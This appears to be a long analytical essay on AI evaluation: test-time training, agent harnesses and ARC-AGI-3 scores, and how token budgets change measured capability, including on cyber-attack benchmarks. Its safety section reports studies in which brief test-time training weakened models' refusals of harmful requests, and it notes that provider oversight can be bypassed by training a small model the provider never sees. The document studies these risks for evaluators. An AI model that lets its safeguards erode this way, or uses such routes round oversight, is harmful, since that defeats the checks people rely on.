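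In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and stored what the model learns as text. The model writes two sets of notes, one on how to write programs that run correctly and the other on ideas that have raised the score, and consults them before later attempts. The system beat the published results of test-time training in all nine comparisons, across five mathematical problems and three models. On Erdős's problem, it reached 0.380862 with gpt-oss-120b. With an 8-billion-weight model, it used about 84% less computation than test-time training.

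But the margins are tiny, and Liu and colleagues took the test-time training results from the original papers rather than rerunning the methods, so chance could account for some of the differences. When they ran gpt-oss-120b on Erdős's problem without notes or training, building on earlier solutions, it reached only 0.380945. Yuksekgonul and colleagues got a better result, 0.380906, from separate attempts. Adding training to the notes made the 8-billion-weight model worse on both problems where Liu and colleagues tried it. The results are good evidence that discoveries of this kind don't require weight updates, and weaker evidence that notes are better than weight updates.

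Other systems have since beaten both of the main records. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) lists a bound of 0.380871 on Erdős's problem from the company Together AI. By August 2026, the fastest TriMul entry on the public leaderboard ran in 1,128 microseconds in one group's tests, compared with 1,131 for K-Search, which uses stronger models with fixed weights, and 1,262 for the TTT-Discover kernel. These tests used different software from the original measurement. A developer with access to a better model may therefore have little need to train a weaker one on the problem.

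### Training a small model to direct a large one

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a compromise called Guidance-TTT. A small model reads a summary of an existing solution and describes in words a possible change, such as a different way to order the pieces in a packing problem. A much larger model then writes the complete program. The system scores the program and trains only the small model.

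This takes less compute than training the large model. It also makes low scores easier to interpret. A complete program can score low because the idea is bad or because a good idea was coded badly. If the programmer is capable and never changes, a low score is stronger evidence that the idea is bad, although the programmer can still make mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to direct GLM-5.2, a much larger open model. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, the system scored 91.9 out of 100, compared with 89.1 for the best human solution and 84.8 for the same system without the training. On the TriMul kernel, training the small model reduced the running time by only 2.5%. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to write complete programs without the large model, it scored 41.6 on the packing puzzle, presumably because it can't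 program well enough.

The large model mattered at least as much as the training. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the programs in place of GLM-5.2, Guidance-TTT's packing score fell to 83.2, close to the 83.7 that TTT-Discover achieved by training gpt-oss-120b itself. This run cost about $120, compared with $283 for TTT-Discover, because it made 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600, although each attempt cost almost three times as much.

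The arrangement matters for control because the large model's owner does not have to take part in the training. Jiang and colleagues also ran the system with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the programmer, and it scored 85.3. A customer can do this through an ordinary paid service while training a small open model that the provider never sees. The provider could truthfully report that the large model's weights had not changed, even though the system using that model had been trained on the problem.

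### A score the system can learn from

TTT-Discover needs a *continuous* score, one that can register small improvements. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe problems with rare or yes-or-no rewards as future work. The reason lies in the update, which gives each attempt the weight

weight = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR)

and reinforces attempts whose weight is above 1. If the task is to prove a theorem and all 512 attempts fail, every weight is exactly 1 and, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing. AlphaProof's easier versions of a problem offer one way round this, because the model can succeed at some of them and learn from that.

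The score also has to measure what the user wants. It does in Erdős's problem, where anyone can check a proposed construction and calculate the bound it proves. This is less clear for the kernel. The organisers of the TriMul competition confirmed that the winning program met the rules, but warned that its use of lower-precision numbers might make it numerically unstable in full workloads.

TTT-Discover also improved a program that removes noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising its score on a standard benchmark from 0.64 to 0.71 on data kept out of training. An evolutionary search with fixed model weights scored 0.70, so training the model contributed little of the gain. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights.

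A program can also give wrong answers on cases that weren't used to score it. Jiang and colleagues had their system write fast solvers for the lasso, a statistical method for picking out relevant variables. One version, written by gpt-oss-120b, exceeded the permitted error on two of four real datasets that the system hadn't used. The versions written by GLM-5.2 passed on all four. Checking a solver on new data takes little compute compared with the search, and without such checks a user would have had no reason to doubt the faulty one.

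Errors in the scorer are also harder to undo once training has begun. If an evolutionary search exploits a bug in the scorer, the operator can fix it and delete the affected programs from the database. Test-time training also shifts the weights towards writing such programs, so the operator must restore an earlier copy of the weights too.

### Whether earlier safety tests still apply

A safety test examines one set of weights, but test-time training changes those weights. The update can unintentionally alter the model's refusals, which also depend on the weights. The test results may still hold, because the change is often small and temporary, and TTT-Discover penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Learning to speed up a kernel, for example, may not change how a model responds to a request for help with a weapon.

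Khattar and colleagues tested this on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using majority-vote rewards. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from three collections, before and after training. When the models trained only on mathematics problems, the compliance rate changed by between −6 and +2 percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other. The original results therefore held up fairly well for narrow technical training.

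When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless prompts, ordinary requests to follow an instruction, to the mathematics problems used in training, compliance with harmful requests rose in all three models for which they report this test. They suggest that the training rewarded the models for following instructions in general, including harmful ones. This is the more worrying result for a deployed system, because most of what people ask an assistant to do is a harmless instruction.

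When the training material included harmful requests, the models usually became more likely to refuse. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training amplifies whatever behaviour already dominates, but some of their figures don't fit. On one collection, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct complied with 74% of requests before training and none afterwards, while the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went from 82% to 94%. Their explanation of why the shift towards refusal was so strong fits these results better. The voting system compares the endings of answers, and refusals tend to end in the same few words while harmful answers vary, so refusals can win the vote even when most answers comply. An evaluator could not have predicted from the original compliance rates alone whether each model would become more or less compliant.

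Adding harmful requests to the training mix also reduced every model's gains in mathematics compared with training on mathematics alone, and some models ended up worse than they started. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 6.5% to 14.0% in the mathematics-only run but fell to zero in one of the mixed runs.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested a much briefer update, in which a model trains for a few steps on the text of a request and then answers it. They used 50 harmful requests and counted a request as a failure if any of ten answers to it was unsafe. Across seven open models, the average failure rate rose from 4% to 17%, although the models were given no examples of harmful answers. The two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, stayed close to their original rates, but training on data chosen by someone with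 bad intentions made them unsafe too.

More training did not always mean more harm. In two of the small models, the failure rate rose after one training step but was below its original level after ten. Testing at only one point in training can therefore miss a problem that appears at another.

Neither study examined a leading commercial model, or a model trained at length on one technical problem, as in TTT-Discover. Even so, both give evaluators a reason to test the update procedure as well as the original weights. Evaluators could run the procedure on the kinds of material users are likely to supply, and repeat the safety tests at several stages. Antonelli and colleagues call for such evaluations, which measure how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights.

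Such tests cover only a sample of the models that will be used, since each user's data can produce a different one. If a system gives a dangerous answer and then discards its updated weights, an investigator who tests the original model may find nothing wrong with it. To examine the model that gave the answer, the investigator would need a saved copy of the update or a record detailed enough to reproduce it.

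## Tools, memory and the software around the model

Test-time training stores what a system learns by updating the model's weights. A harness, the software around the model, can instead store it as text and add that text to the model's later inputs, leaving the weights unchanged. It can also give the model tools and let it use the result of one action to choose the next.

### Acting, observing and acting again

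An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a search or a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then proposes another action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, describe one round in roughly this way:

observation = Observe(raw signal; memory)

context = Context(goal; observations so far; memory)

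proposal = Model(context)

If the harness's rules allow the proposed action, the harness executes it, the environment changes, and the harness updates its memory for the next round. Memory is separate from the environment. In a programming task, the files are part of the environment, and the agent's notes about them are part of memory. If someone else edits a file, the notes are out of date, and the agent has to reread the file to find out.

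The loop helps most when a second query depends on the answer to the first. Suppose an agent must find the phone number of a document's author in a company with 500 employees. It needs two queries, one to find the author's name and one to look up that person's number. A system that has to fix both queries before seeing any result must guess the name. A random guess has a 0.2% chance of being right, and 64 independent attempts raise this only to 12%. If the task is to find the number of the author's manager instead, the agent needs only one more query, but the other system must guess both names correctly, and its chance per attempt drops to one in 250,000.

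Zhai and colleagues found in their search experiment that guessing works much better when pretraining has already made the missing link likely. A model can also avoid some rounds by writing a short program that looks up the author and passes the name to the second query, but it has to know in advance what to do with the result. If the search shows that two people wrote the document, or an error message reveals an unexpected problem, the model must see this before it can plan the next step.

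### What tools supply and what memory supplies

Tools give a model facts, exact calculation, feedback and the ability to act in the world. Without a calculator, a model can multiply two 20-digit numbers by writing out the steps, but this takes 400 single-digit products. If it gets each product right 99.9% of the time, it gets all 400 right only 67% of the time.

Memory keeps an agent's earlier work available, including what its tools returned. Feedback can't accumulate without it, because an agent that loses an error message may well repeat the mistake. But without tools, even an agent with perfect memory can only reread the original question and its own thoughts.

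### Retained reasoning and compaction

A model's *context* is the text it can read at one time. Long tasks produce more text than fits, so the harness has to leave something out.

Many reasoning models write a private chain of thought before each visible reply. Some harnesses discard this text after every turn. *Retained reasoning* means keeping it in the conversation so that the model can use it on later turns.

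A model can use far fewer tokens if it can still read its earlier reasoning. Suppose it needs 5,000 tokens to work out the rules of a game and 200 to choose each move. Over 50 moves, it would use 260,000 tokens if it had to work out the rules again each time, but only 15,000 if it could still read its first explanation.

Even with retained reasoning, a long conversation eventually fills the context. The harness can then delete the oldest messages, which is called *rolling truncation*, or replace earlier text with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Truncation removes material by age, regardless of its importance. Compaction can preserve an important early discovery, but anything missing from the summary is lost, and a mistake in the summary may mislead the model from then on.

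### A benchmark of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in ARC Prize's series, is a good test of memory because agents have to learn while they play. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. An agent can press a few keys or click on a cell, but it has to find out by trying what these actions do and how to win. ARC Prize checked during design that even a million random moves would not win any level after the first.

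The scoring rewards efficiency. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the score for a completed level is

level score = (actions a typical successful human needed / actions the agent needed)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score zero, and reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions.

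When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5%. The official harness gave each model a short instruction to play and win, and carried its replies forward between turns. ARC Prize excluded specially designed harnesses because it wanted to measure the models, and a harness can contain a great deal of its designer's intelligence.

### Two settings and a threefold increase

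OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models. ARC Prize had already studied recordings of two earlier models to find what they were doing wrong, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI concluded from recordings of Sol that much of the model's confusion came from the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the limit left room for at most 42 frames. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions, so the harness would have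 dropped the first frames before even an efficient player finished the level.

OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. The company also has an interest in the higher score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

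### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its *Standard* harness is the minimal interface that it offers every model, in which the model chooses what to carry forward in visible notes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the context features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run on the semi-private games:

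| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The table confirms press reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness, and the run cost slightly less. With the adapter, higher reasoning effort made the run cheaper, presumably because the model needed fewer turns.

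The "none" setting turns off private reasoning, but Astra could still write out its working in visible replies. ARC Prize found that its notes often contained a compact code for the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. Because there is no private reasoning to retain at this setting, retention can hardly explain the 61-point gap. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter keeps the conversation, is a more likely cause.

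Astra probably left many games unfinished on the Standard harness, although a score of 62.7% could in principle come from finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline. Counting each game at each effort level as one case, ARC Prize found 167 cases, across the public and semi-private games, in which Astra solved the game with both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six effort levels, there were 480 cases, and the adapter's scores suggest that few of the failures happened with the adapter. In the 167 cases solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard harness.

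ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run, so we can conclude little from the small differences among the adapter's scores. The gap between the harnesses is far too large to attribute to variation between runs, and it appears at every effort level.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores differ in both model and harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that its own launch coverage made this mistake, and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, both on the Standard harness. Switching from Sol to Astra on that harness adds 55 of the 92 points, and changing the harness then adds the other 37.

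Changing the harness first would give a different split. If Sol's 38.3% on the public games also held on the semi-private ones, the harness would account for about 30 points and the model for about 62. This split is unreliable because the two sets differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize's paper and testing policy conflict on which is harder. But the example shows why there may be no single number for the harness's share of a score.

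### Did the harness supply the ability or suppress it?

Only the software around Astra's weights changed between the two tests, so the software may have supplied the missing capability. ARC Prize had reason to be wary of such gains. In March, it reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one variant of a game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, Opus scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness seems to have contained a strategy that suited the first game but not the second. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, which requires no intelligent model.

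Unlike these, the adapter contains no solutions or advice about the games, and it preserves only what comes from the game or from Astra's own work. It also did well across games that outsiders had not been able to study. These facts favour OpenAI's explanation that the official harness suppresses what the model can do. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning, as they do in its own products. A harness that discards the reasoning makes the model start it again on every move.

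But the word "suppressed" is misleading, because a model has no natural performance for a harness to interfere with. It can't play at all without one, so neither score measures Astra alone. The people who set the human baseline remembered their own thoughts between moves, so the adapter is closer to their conditions in that respect. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common interface for comparing models, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. These are good reasons to publish the 62.7%, but they don't show that it is the most Astra can do.

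### Swapping the model and the harness separately

As a thought experiment with invented scores, suppose we test a strong model and a weak one in three different harnesses: a bare one, one that contains worked solutions, and one that only keeps the model's own notes.

| Model | Bare harness | Harness with solutions | Harness that keeps notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak | 2% | 95% | 4% |

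Testing only the strong model doesn't show why its score rose, because both fuller harnesses raise it from 40% to 97%. The weak model's scores help distinguish the two explanations. If the harness contains the solutions, the weak model can use them too. If it only keeps notes, it mainly helps models that write useful ones. In that case, the strong model's 97% depends on both the notes and the model's ability to write them well.

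Zhang and colleagues measure how far a combination departs from what its parts would predict:

interaction = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

For the strong model with the note-keeping harness, compared with the bare one, the interaction is 97 − 68.5 − 50.5 + 35.75, or about 14 points, so the combination does better than the averages for the model and the harness would suggest. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides scores on medical tasks in a similar way. It also separates out the variation between repeated runs, which can't be distinguished from the interaction if each combination is tested only once.

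In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) come closest to running this experiment on ARC-AGI-3. They asked several models to write their own harnesses, then swapped some of the harnesses between models. Harnesses written by Sol did not help Terra or Luna, which had both scored near the bottom. With harnesses written by Claude Sonnet, Sol also scored near the bottom. A good harness therefore did not supply the ability that Terra and Luna lacked, but a bad one could hold back a much better player. Lehmann and Vahdati did not test every combination, such as Sol with a harness written by Terra.

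They also ran one unchanged harness ten times with Sol on the same twenty games. The scores ranged from 43% to 55%, so a difference of a few points between two harnesses can easily be due to chance.

Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with the harnesses it wrote for itself, close to its score through the adapter. These were public games, which Astra might have encountered in training, but the result suggests that its ability does not depend on a particular piece of software. Sol's scores varied much more. The figures below come from OpenAI, Lehmann and Vahdati, and other research groups they cite, all using public games. ARC Prize has not verified them, and the effort settings differ.

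| Harness used with GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Written by Sol, after two revisions | 28.6% or 41.9%, depending on effort |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding harness | 61.1% |
| Twin, built around a model of the game world | 93.3% |
| Tycho, built around a model of the game world | 100% |

Harnesses like Twin and Tycho have the agent build an explicit model of how the game works. This is general advice about how to explore, but people chose it and built the software around it, and Tycho's developers used all 25 public games to select their final version. The top scores therefore owe a good deal to human design. *Schema* (2026), another research project, reports that scores with Claude models rose from 43% to 99% when its own harness replaced a general coding harness. It concludes that leading models can already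 understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. That conclusion is too strong, because the same scores could also have come from a harness that supplied a method the model would not have found.

Extra computation doesn't fully explain these gains either. Another harness, Retrodict, reportedly reached 99.86% with Sol for about $26 per game, while two of the harnesses Sol wrote scored about 44% for $31 to $38 per game. Lehmann and Vahdati note that the successful systems keep the full record of play available, while Sol's harnesses relied on short notes. When Sol revised one harness to make independent calls with a limited notebook instead of continuing the same conversation, the score dropped from 44% to 22%, though other parts of the harness changed too.

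### Evidence from other tasks

On SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, changing the harness can affect scores about as much as changing the model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one harness scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. Across different harnesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%.

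The harness seemed to matter less for stronger models. With Claude Opus 4.5, a harness of roughly 100 lines of Python scored 76.8%, and a much more elaborate one scored 77.6%. Perhaps better models can do what the harness used to do for them. But the survey lists fewer harnesses for the newer models, which would make the range look narrower anyway, and large differences remain elsewhere. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single leading model. In one comparison, adding a search assistant to the harness reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

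No harness is best for every model. Zhang and colleagues tested four general-purpose harnesses with four models on tasks such as programming and using online services, and the rankings changed with the model and the task. OpenCode did best on average, but another harness could still be better for a particular model. *Mingbird* (2026) describes similar results from other researchers, including a comparison of three harnesses and five models in which the choice of harness changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

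Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each run ended normally with a result that the scoring program could read. This helps distinguish between possible causes of a low score. If a run stops because the harness misread a command, the model may have been able to do the task. If the run ends normally with a wrong answer, the harness may still be the cause, but the model is the more likely one.

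A harness can hide both a model's weaknesses and its strengths. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common commercial design in which the software performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates. Strong and weak models then get the same score. The product may be reliable, but we can infer almost nothing from its score about how the model would behave if it had to decide whether to retry a failed step.

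### When a capability belongs to the model

It makes sense to credit a capability to the model if it appears with several harnesses that contain neither the answer nor a method designed for the task, and if weaker models do not show it with the same harnesses. By this standard, Astra's ability to learn these games belongs mainly to the model, though the model needs adequate memory to use it. Astra's score of 62.7% on the Standard harness measures the narrower ability to learn the games while deciding for itself what to write down.

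A capability belongs to the deployed system if it disappears when someone removes a particular document, tool, permission or human-designed method. Sol's 93% and 100% are better attributed to the deployed system, because general-purpose harnesses raised its performance only part of the way to those figures. The same applies to any capability that requires an effect in the world.

Code that a model writes during a task is harder to classify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help. But Astra wrote the programs and the harness only ran them, so the skill of designing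 the tools belongs to the model, while the speed and accuracy of the search depend on the system.

The boundary between model and harness also shifts as providers add features to their services. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most useful general ideas from harness research will move into the products that companies sell as models. Chain-of-thought reasoning became part of o1 in this way. Anyone can separate the weights from the harness when the weights are published, but outsiders can usually test a commercial model only through the provider's service, which may already use hidden tools or memory.

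People comparing training methods need to use the same harness for each, but an evaluator testing whether a model could help someone do harm should test it with any harness that a user could easily add. Astra's adapter, as TNW notes, uses documented features open to any developer, so ordinary customers could still use a dangerous capability that appeared only with the adapter. Withholding a harness is a weak safeguard if a hundred lines of Python can replace it, and withholding a private database or access to a laboratory machine is more effective.

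## Measuring a capability that depends on the budget

An evaluator who stops a run too soon can underestimate a model, even with the best available harness. Suppose an agent needs at least 12 million tokens to finish a task. If the evaluator stops every attempt at 10 million, the agent will fail every time, even if it gets 64 tries. With a budget of 20 million, the same agent might always succeed.

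The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, has a set of self-contained cybersecurity tasks, six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

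Budgets of this size usually count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its context before each action, so with 100,000 tokens of context, 500 actions use 50 million tokens, even if the model writes only a few hundred each time.

### One point on a curve

One set of runs is enough to measure many budgets. The evaluator gives every run a large cap, records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, and calculates

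score at budget B = (runs that succeeded within B tokens) / (all runs)

If 20 of 100 runs succeed within 1 million tokens and another 10 by 10 million, the score is 20% at 1 million and 30% at 10 million. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, which may be false if the harness shows it how many tokens are left.

Suppose the score keeps rising by ten points with every tenfold increase in the budget, so that

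score = 20 + 10 × log₁₀(B / 1 million)

Suppose also that the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 35%. The model scores 30% at 10 million tokens, so the developer releases it without those safeguards. But the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, so gaining another 5 points takes about 3.2 times as many (10^0.5). A customer who uses 32 million tokens per task can therefore reach the 35% threshold. The developer measured the score at 10 million tokens correctly, but treated it as the highest the model could achieve.

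The 70 runs that failed at 10 million don't all count equally against the model. In some, the agent may have given up or kept repeating a wrong answer. In others, it was still working when the budget ran out. Statisticians call these unfinished runs *censored*, like patients who are still ill when a medical study ends, because nobody knows what would have happened next.

### Larger budgets in cybersecurity tests

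Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results of cybersecurity tests, because models tended to lose track of long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports tests of newer models with much larger budgets, 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 rounds of action in tests by the security company Irregular. Success rates kept rising at the higher budgets, and rose more for newer models than for older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks, or five or six out of about 70, only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

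*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two longer exercises, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network and a seven-step one on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. The 59% is almost certainly a relative increase, because a gain of 59 percentage points on the company network would be about 19 steps, and even the best single run completed only 22. A relative increase of 59% would take Claude Opus 4.6 from its average of 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 15.6.

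Over the period of the study, better models improved results more than bigger budgets did. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Performance on the industrial exercise stayed low, and the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps.

Some models have since reached a plateau. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the company network with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off after completing few steps, and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of them. Folkerts and colleagues' finding of no plateau therefore may not hold for models and budgets they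 didn't test.

### Beyond cybersecurity

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, also ran a controlled experiment on five other benchmarks. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. All six ran in the same simple harness, which used compaction in long runs, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right or how many points it had earned, while in the other half it received only an acknowledgement of the answer. They ran each model five times per task under each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

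The table compares the score at the upper end of the budgets that other evaluators typically use with the score at the larger budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
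| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are substantial, but they varied between models by about as much as the average gain. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, so the gain of 11.7 points is less than two problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it did not. A user who can't check the answers would probably get less than either figure, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful if any of its answers is right, even when nothing in the run identifies which one.

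The small gains in software depend partly on the choice of starting point. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, and its limits correspond to about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. The table starts from the higher figure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) starts from 1 million tokens and reports that a tenfold increase raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The results are compatible, but someone who read only one could misjudge how much the budget matters.

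When models received feedback, 39% of the failures on TerminalBench came from running out of tokens, compared with 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the other failed runs ended because a separate model judged that the agent kept submitting the same answer. A larger token budget alone would therefore do little to improve results on SWE-Bench Pro, though using the budget better might help.

A flat curve of score against tokens shows only that one way of using more tokens has stopped helping. On HealthBench, longer runs barely helped, but splitting the same number of tokens among ten shorter runs raised the share of conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, however, the newest models did slightly worse when their tokens were split this way.

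### The measured speed of progress

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks included in this analysis, were more consistent on five and used fewer tokens on four. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in the budget on three of the benchmarks: the cybersecurity tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath. On the other three, this gain had little to do with a model's release date. AISI reports that newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

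If newer models gain more from a large budget, progress looks faster at that budget. Evaluators often measure progress with a *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a given probability. AISI uses 80%. On its cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made the trend across models released over the past year about 60% steeper. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

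The direction of this effect is believable, but the 14-hour figure is only a rough estimate. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate exceeds the length of any task it tested. AISI also said in May that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The later estimates come from a penalised statistical fit, which can keep an estimate finite when a model solves almost everything, but the result then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

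A fixed token budget constrains long tasks most. For each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a person would take. The number of tokens rose in proportion to the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise much faster than its formula, under which an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Mythos Preview also solved the six longest cybersecurity tasks within 2.5 million tokens on every attempt.

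Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that spending on inference can rise because models use more computation for the same amount of human work, or because they take on larger jobs. The formula helps tell these apart. With a power of 1 or less, the tokens needed per hour of human work stay the same or fall as tasks get longer. This suggests that agents often need large budgets simply because the jobs are large, as a person would need more time for them. The evidence is limited because it includes only the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task and leaves out the tokens used in failed runs.

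### Reasons to use a smaller budget

AISI still uses a small budget of 2.5 million tokens for the tests behind its long-running time-horizon series, although it says that this understates what models can do. The limit lets AISI compare models over time and keeps some tasks difficult enough to measure. This is reasonable as long as people read the results as progress at 2.5 million tokens. The results are much less useful for judging whether a model with a larger budget is dangerous.

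A small budget can also be enough for older models, which often plateau early. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving sooner than their successors. AISI notes that results from METR, a research non-profit, suggest that gains on some software tasks may stop at high budgets.

Cost is a weaker reason for a leading developer. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, which is trivial for a company that trains leading models but could matter to a university group that tests many of them. The cost also grows quickly for harder work. On MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

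Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at very small budgets, because few attempts succeed, and at very large ones, because hopeless attempts continue for too long. AISI suggests testing at the budget where it is lowest. That is useful for estimating a task's cost, but it is a poor way to find the most a model can do. In the invented example, suppose a million tokens cost 20 cents and every run uses its full budget. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises the score from 20% to 30% and the cost per success from $1 to about $6.70. Someone who badly wants a dangerous answer may be willing to pay the extra $5.70.

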